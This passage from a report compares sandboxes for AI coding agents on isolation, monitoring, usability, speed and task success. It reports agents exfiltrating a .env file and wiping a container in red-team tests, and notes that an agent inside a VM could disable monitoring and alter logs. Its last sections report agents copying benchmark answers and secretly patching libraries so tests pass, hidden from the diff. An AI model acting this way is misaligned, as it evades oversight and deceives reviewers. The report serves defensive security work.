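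Using a dev container is voluntary, because Claude Code also runs outside it. To require a container or virtual machine, a company has to distribute Claude Code only inside an approved image and use separate management software to block it elsewhere.

The command sandbox is the easiest form of isolation to enforce but also the narrowest, because it does not cover file tools, hooks or local MCP servers. In Kapner and colleagues' study, 24.5% of the 1,063 setups that configured MCP servers included at least one package without a fixed version. A later installation could therefore run different code from the version someone had reviewed, outside the sandbox and with the developer's full access.

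Managed settings for Claude Code also don't control other agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 91% of respondents used at least two AI coding tools and 74% used at least three. A developer who finds the company's Claude Code policy annoying could switch to a different agent. A company that wants consistent limits has to configure each permitted agent separately or control which programs can run.

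Leaving the choice to individuals produces very uneven results. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. The researchers recommend that teams agree on what agents may do, because otherwise an agent's autonomy depends more on who is using it than on the task.

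Claude Cowork lets administrators limit which folders employees can share with the virtual machine, so the boundary depends less on each employee's judgement.

### Why security software can't see inside a virtual machine

An operating-system sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the host, so a company's endpoint detection software can usually monitor them. If `npm test` starts an unfamiliar program that opens an SSH key, the software may raise an alarm.

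In a virtual machine, the guest's own kernel manages the agent's processes. The host's security software can detect only the program that runs the virtual machine, which Anthropic's engineers describe as "an opaque hypervisor process". The isolation that protects the host from the agent's code therefore also prevents this software from inspecting that code. Processes in containers on a Linux host remain visible to the host, but on Macs and Windows PCs, Docker runs containers inside a virtual machine, which hides their processes too.

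Nagashima warns that an agent with administrator rights inside the virtual machine can turn off the machine's firewall. The agent could presumably also turn off any monitoring software a company installs there. It could change activity records stored inside the machine too, so they aren't reliable evidence after an attack.

Sending logs off the machine as events happen is safer. According to Anthropic's *monitoring usage* documentation, managed settings can fix the destination for Claude Code's logs. At startup, Claude Code removes any conflicting destination a developer has set. A project can still turn off a category of logs unless the administrator or the person starting Claude Code has set the option for that category, so administrators should set these options as well as the destination.

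These logs come from the harness, so they can record that Claude ran `npm test` but not necessarily which files the tests opened. A proxy outside the virtual machine can record some of what the logs miss by tracking where the code connects.

For many individual developers, this loss of visibility changes little, since only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited agent actions. It matters much more to a company that must show regulators or customers that it monitors every work computer. Such a company might reasonably choose an operating-system sandbox that its security software can monitor, even though a virtual machine would contain an attack better. If it chooses the virtual machine, it needs the logs and network proxy in place before employees start using it.

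## Comparative tests: speed, compatibility and ease of use

Prasakis wrote 23 pass-or-fail tests based on the survey's most common complaints, which were about file sharing, networking and setup. The tests were for microVM products on Macs, including SideKernel, the sandbox Prasakis was building. Other researchers have measured how much time isolation adds and how many tasks an agent still completes under restrictions. These measurements probably matter more to someone deciding whether to use a sandbox at all.

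### Twenty-three tests on a Mac

*SideKernel* compares products that run a microVM on the user's own Mac and provide a shell for terminal agents such as Claude Code. Six products qualified, but Prasakis couldn't get one, VibeBox, to work on either of two Macs. A product passed a test if it had a documented feature for the task, and failed if the user had to work around the sandbox.

| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
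|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Docker Sandboxes passed every networking test. It was the only product that listed the domains a sandbox had contacted, and users could allow or block each one from the same screen. Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM could forward a port only if the user named it before the sandbox started, which is awkward for a developer who doesn't yet know which port a server will use. These three also did worse on setup, because they came with no agent installed, no store for secrets and no way to save the state of a running machine.

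SideKernel did best on file sharing, partly because it was the only one to pass both clipboard tests, pasting an image into Claude Code and copying text out. Docker's documentation now describes both features, so Docker may have added them since the test.

All five products failed one of the file-sharing tests. Prasakis ran a program in each sandbox to watch a file for changes, then edited that file on the Mac. The program never received notice of the edit. Linux programs get these notices from their own kernel, but an edit made on the Mac goes through the Mac's kernel.

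Development servers often rely on file-change notices to reload a page when someone saves a file. A developer who edits code on the Mac while the server runs in the microVM may see an old version of the page, because the notice may not reach the server. Many of these tools can check files at regular intervals instead, which uses some processor time. The agent's own edits should still trigger a reload, because they happen inside the microVM. An operating-system sandbox avoids the problem because the editor and the server share a kernel.

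#### How much the scores mean

The tie at 19 depends on how Prasakis applied the rules. One test requires that the user can bring in a file from outside the mounted folder without typing a command on the host. Prasakis passed Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM even though each used such a command. Under the written definition, each would lose a point and SideKernel would come first alone. If Docker's clipboard features count, Docker Sandboxes would come first whether or not host commands are allowed.

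The total also gives every test equal weight, so copying text out of Claude Code counts as much as a network allowlist. A pass means only that a feature exists. Prasakis added notes on how many extra steps each feature takes, but these don't affect the score, and they come from one person who built one of the products. A better test would time several developers getting the same project running in each sandbox.

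The gap between 19 and 12 is large enough to matter despite these objections. It doesn't necessarily reflect badly on Microsandbox and SmolVM, which mainly serve programs that start sandboxes automatically, so their makers had less reason to add features for a person at a terminal.

### What SideKernel's conveniences risk

SideKernel runs a small Linux system on Apple's Virtualization framework. The user types `sk` in a project folder to get a shell inside a new microVM, or `sclaude` to start Claude Code there directly. SideKernel copies in the user's Claude Code skills and plugins, and a credential proxy on the Mac handles the Claude login. Several other conveniences weaken the boundary:

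| Convenience | How it works | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mounting | The current folder is readable and writable inside the microVM | The agent can read, change or destroy anything in it |
| Automatic port forwarding | A port that opens in the sandbox also opens on the Mac's localhost | A malicious program can offer a service there |
| Open network | The sandbox can contact any address until the user turns on a "kill switch" | Code can send out anything in the mounted folder |
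| Saved setup | The `save` command keeps packages and settings for later sandboxes | Anything harmful the agent left behind comes back too |

Prasakis lists the first two risks as deliberate choices, and the other two follow from the design. Automatic mounting matches what Claude Code can reach when it runs on the host, so it won't surprise users. But a new terminal window normally opens in the home directory, so someone who types `sk` without first changing folders would presumably mount all of it, including the SSH keys that the microVM was meant to keep from the agent.

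The open network is the most serious of the four problems. SideKernel has no allowlist, so the network is either open or, with the kill switch on, blocked except for Anthropic's API. `npm install` can't download anything while the switch is on, so a developer who often adds packages will probably leave it off. Docker Sandboxes handle this case much better because they have a network policy. Prasakis plans to add an allowlist, and notes that nobody has yet done a formal security review of SideKernel.

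### Comparisons across different kinds of boundary

Prasakis tested only microVMs, so the 23 tests don't show whether a lighter sandbox would be easier to use. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), from Kudelski Security, compares Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox with two lighter tools, nono and NVIDIA's OpenShell, which combines kernel rules with Docker.

The two lighter tools, OpenShell and nono, require different kinds of effort. NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026), which recommends the company's own OpenShell, describes a two-command setup, after which the tool applies a default policy and starts the agent. According to *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026), OpenShell fixes its file and process rules when it creates the sandbox, but lets users change network rules while the agent works. Users can therefore quickly allow a missing domain,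 but must recreate the sandbox to add a missing folder. nono applies its limits for the life of the process. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) reports that it works on Windows only through WSL2, because native enforcement is still under research.

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, published in September 2026, tested what such tools stop in practice. The firm built a fake project with API keys in a `.env` file, placed more fake secrets outside it, and told agents running Claude models to attack both. It turned off approval prompts so that only the sandboxes stood in the way. None of the four sandboxes blocked all six kinds of attack:

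- Claude Code's built-in sandbox blocked harmful writes, but the agent read the `.env` file and uploaded it with `curl`. This is the gap described earlier for users who skip prompts.
- nono couldn't block a single file such as `.env` inside an allowed folder on Linux, and its network limits needed careful configuration.
- A Docker-based sandbox of TNG's own hid the `.env` file and restricted the network. The agent had administrator rights inside and wiped the container's file system, but the host was unharmed.
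- OMAC, a wrapper that TNG also built, hid the `.env` file, blocked access outside the project and sent network traffic through a proxy. Users build up its policy by answering prompts.

TNG chose the attacks and its own two products did best, so the ranking may be biased. The result for Claude Code is easier to trust because it follows from Anthropic's documented defaults. OMAC's approach shows that stricter limits can bring prompts back, at least until the user has answered enough of them.

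### How much time isolation adds

Sandlock, the Linux sandbox by Wang and Zheng, is for agents that run dozens of short commands a minute. It needs no administrator rights and no machine image. It separates rules that the kernel can apply alone from decisions that depend on what a command does while it runs.

The folders a command may write to are set before it starts, so Landlock and seccomp enforce that limit in the kernel. Permission to contact a server depends on the address the command requests, so the kernel pauses the request and passes it to a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the command can't swap in a different address after the check.

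The supervisor can also change the rules partway through a task, for example by allowing network access while `npm install` runs and cutting it off when the test runner starts. It can hold back a command's file changes until the user or the harness accepts or discards them. Less conveniently, Sandlock doesn't accept patterns such as `*.openai.com`, because it looks up each permitted host name once, at the start.

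#### Startup

Wang and Zheng timed `echo`, a command that only prints text, on an ordinary Linux computer. It took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, including 5 milliseconds of overhead, and about 44 times as long in Docker. They also give rough startup times for other tools, which they did not measure themselves. Pillar Security, a vendor, gives figures for two hosted products.

| Type of isolation | Approximate startup time | Source |
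|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Wang and Zheng |
| Bubblewrap or the similar tool firejail | 30 ms | Wang and Zheng |
| Daytona container | 90 ms | Pillar Security |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 ms | Wang and Zheng |
| E2B's Firecracker microVM | 150 ms | Pillar Security |
| gVisor | 200 ms | Wang and Zheng |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms | Wang and Zheng |

These times come from different machines and setups, so small differences mean little. Startup time matters only when each command gets a new sandbox. If an agent runs 300 commands in a session, a startup time of 30 milliseconds adds 9 seconds in total, and 300 milliseconds adds a minute and a half. A dev container or a Docker Sandbox starts once and runs all 300 commands, so the user waits only at the beginning. Sandlock's faster startup therefore helps a harness that isolates every command separately, but it makes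 almost no difference for the way most developers use containers.

*Readie* (2026) measures the effect over whole tasks by replaying code that Claude Haiku 5.5 had written for several sets of data analysis problems. The same code ran in each benchmark's own sandbox and in Readie, a faster one. On two of the sets, Readie's quicker startup made the runs 1.2 times as fast, saving 0.45 hours over 419 tasks (about four seconds each) and 0.28 hours over 408 (about two and a half seconds each). Because the code was identical, changing the sandbox couldn't affect how many answers were right.

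#### Work inside the sandbox

Isolation may slow a program a little or not at all once it is running. Wang and Zheng measured the same throughput for the in-memory database Redis inside Sandlock as outside it, and about 76% of that throughput in Docker. Redis handles huge numbers of tiny network requests, so these results are a poor guide to how much isolation slows compiling code or running tests.

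The Redis result also used Sandlock's default rules, which the kernel enforces without the supervisor. When the supervisor has to check each message against an allowlist of hosts, a small exchange takes 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is slower than Docker. An agent that needs an allowlist would have this delay, but it is tiny compared with a call to a language model, which can take seconds.

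Copying files can take longer than enforcing rules. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a prototype that saves a copy of the workspace before a risky command so that it can undo any damage. Installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds directly on the host and 6.51 seconds in the prototype, and most of the extra time was spent copying a 250 MB project. The paper reports an overhead of 14.5%, but the times it lists give 39%. The delay would grow with the size of the project, but a system called DeltaBox avoids this by saving only what has changed, which takes a few milliseconds, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

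None of these tests timed a large build or a full test suite in a microVM or under gVisor, which is where a developer would be most likely to notice a slowdown. Wang and Zheng say gVisor slows build tools, but give no measurement. Few of the sandbox users in Prasakis's survey complained about slowness, which is a little reassuring.

#### Compatibility

Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node, `make` and the test tool `pytest` unmodified in Sandlock, after giving each access to its temporary folders. Ten checks of Sandlock's limits, such as an attempt to read a forbidden file, also gave the expected results. These tests are encouraging but brief, and they omit the tools that cause the most trouble in other sandboxes, such as Docker and database clients that connect to remote servers. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and does not start on older kernels. Wang works for the company that makes Sandlock.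 Both authors still recommend a microVM when hostile code from several customers runs on one machine.

### Does isolation reduce the number of tasks an agent completes?

A few seconds of delay matter much less than an agent that fails. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested twelve models, each in a harness such as Claude Code or Codex, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work in a Linux terminal. Each agent tried every task three times under each of three policies:

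- The open policy gave the agent administrator rights, unrestricted network access and a writable file system.
- The non-root policy took away administrator rights and changed nothing else.
- The strict policy also limited the network to an allowlist, made most of the file system read-only and blocked ways of regaining privileges.

Under the strict policy, the success rates of all twelve agents fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost but its success rate fell by 18 points. Blocked agents rarely gave up early and usually ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, so a developer might wait a long time for code that doesn't work.

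The strict policy made seven tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. These tasks could account for up to 7.9 points of any agent's loss, however well it adapted. Two of the benchmark's checking scripts also rejected valid solutions under the strict policy, which overstates the average loss by up to about one point.

Davidovich and colleagues also ran two of the models in each other's harnesses. The success rates for these four combinations suggest which restriction does the most damage:

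| Model and harness | Open | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Codex | 76.8% | 65.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build | 34.5% | 27.3% | 25.5% |

In every row, most or all of the loss came from removing administrator rights. Adding the network and file limits changed the rate by less than three points, and in one case improved it. Each figure comes from 267 runs, so differences that small could be chance. The extra limits raised costs by about 8% for Luna in Codex and 51% for Grok 4.5 in Grok Build.

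An agent on a developer's own computer normally runs as an ordinary user, so host execution is closer to the non-root policy than to the open one. For these two models, moving from the non-root policy to a strict sandbox only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. A microVM in which the agent has administrator rights, such as a Docker Sandbox, might let it complete more tasks than it could on the host. This is an inference, because every run took place in a cloud sandbox. Terminal-Bench also expects agents to install system software, which a developer's computer often has already.

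The experiment probably makes strict limits look more disruptive than they are in daily use. The agents saw only ordinary error messages, without the explanations of blocked commands that helped Cursor's agents recover. Nobody was present to approve exceptions either, so some tasks failed that would otherwise have led to approval prompts.

#### Tasks that need the network

In a much smaller experiment, reported in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave one small model harmless tasks in a sandbox with no network access. It completed 6 of 8 runs in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second, and every failure was on a task that required an upload. The uploads worked again when a program on the host sent approved requests for the agent. The second set had a lower completion rate because a larger share of its tasks involved an upload, so a team could roughly forecast its own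 failures by counting the tasks that need to reach another machine.

Agents can score very high on ordinary programming tasks even with network limits. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), where the harness controls network access at each phase of a run, the best model solved 97.5% of 642 tasks. When the network was left open, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own repository, which may contain the answer, in 25 of 642 runs. If an agent scores lower in a sandbox, part of the drop may therefore come from losing the chance to copy answers.

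With the network closed, some agents took a different shortcut. They could not download a corrected library, so they edited the copy stored on the machine or set up a local server that supplied a made-up version. Neither change appeared in the diff, the list of edits that a reviewer reads. In a real project, the tests would pass inside the sandbox but could fail everywhere else. Grading each solution in a fresh container, as the benchmark does, exposes the problem, and a developer can do the same by rerunning the tests in a clean environment before merging the agent's work.
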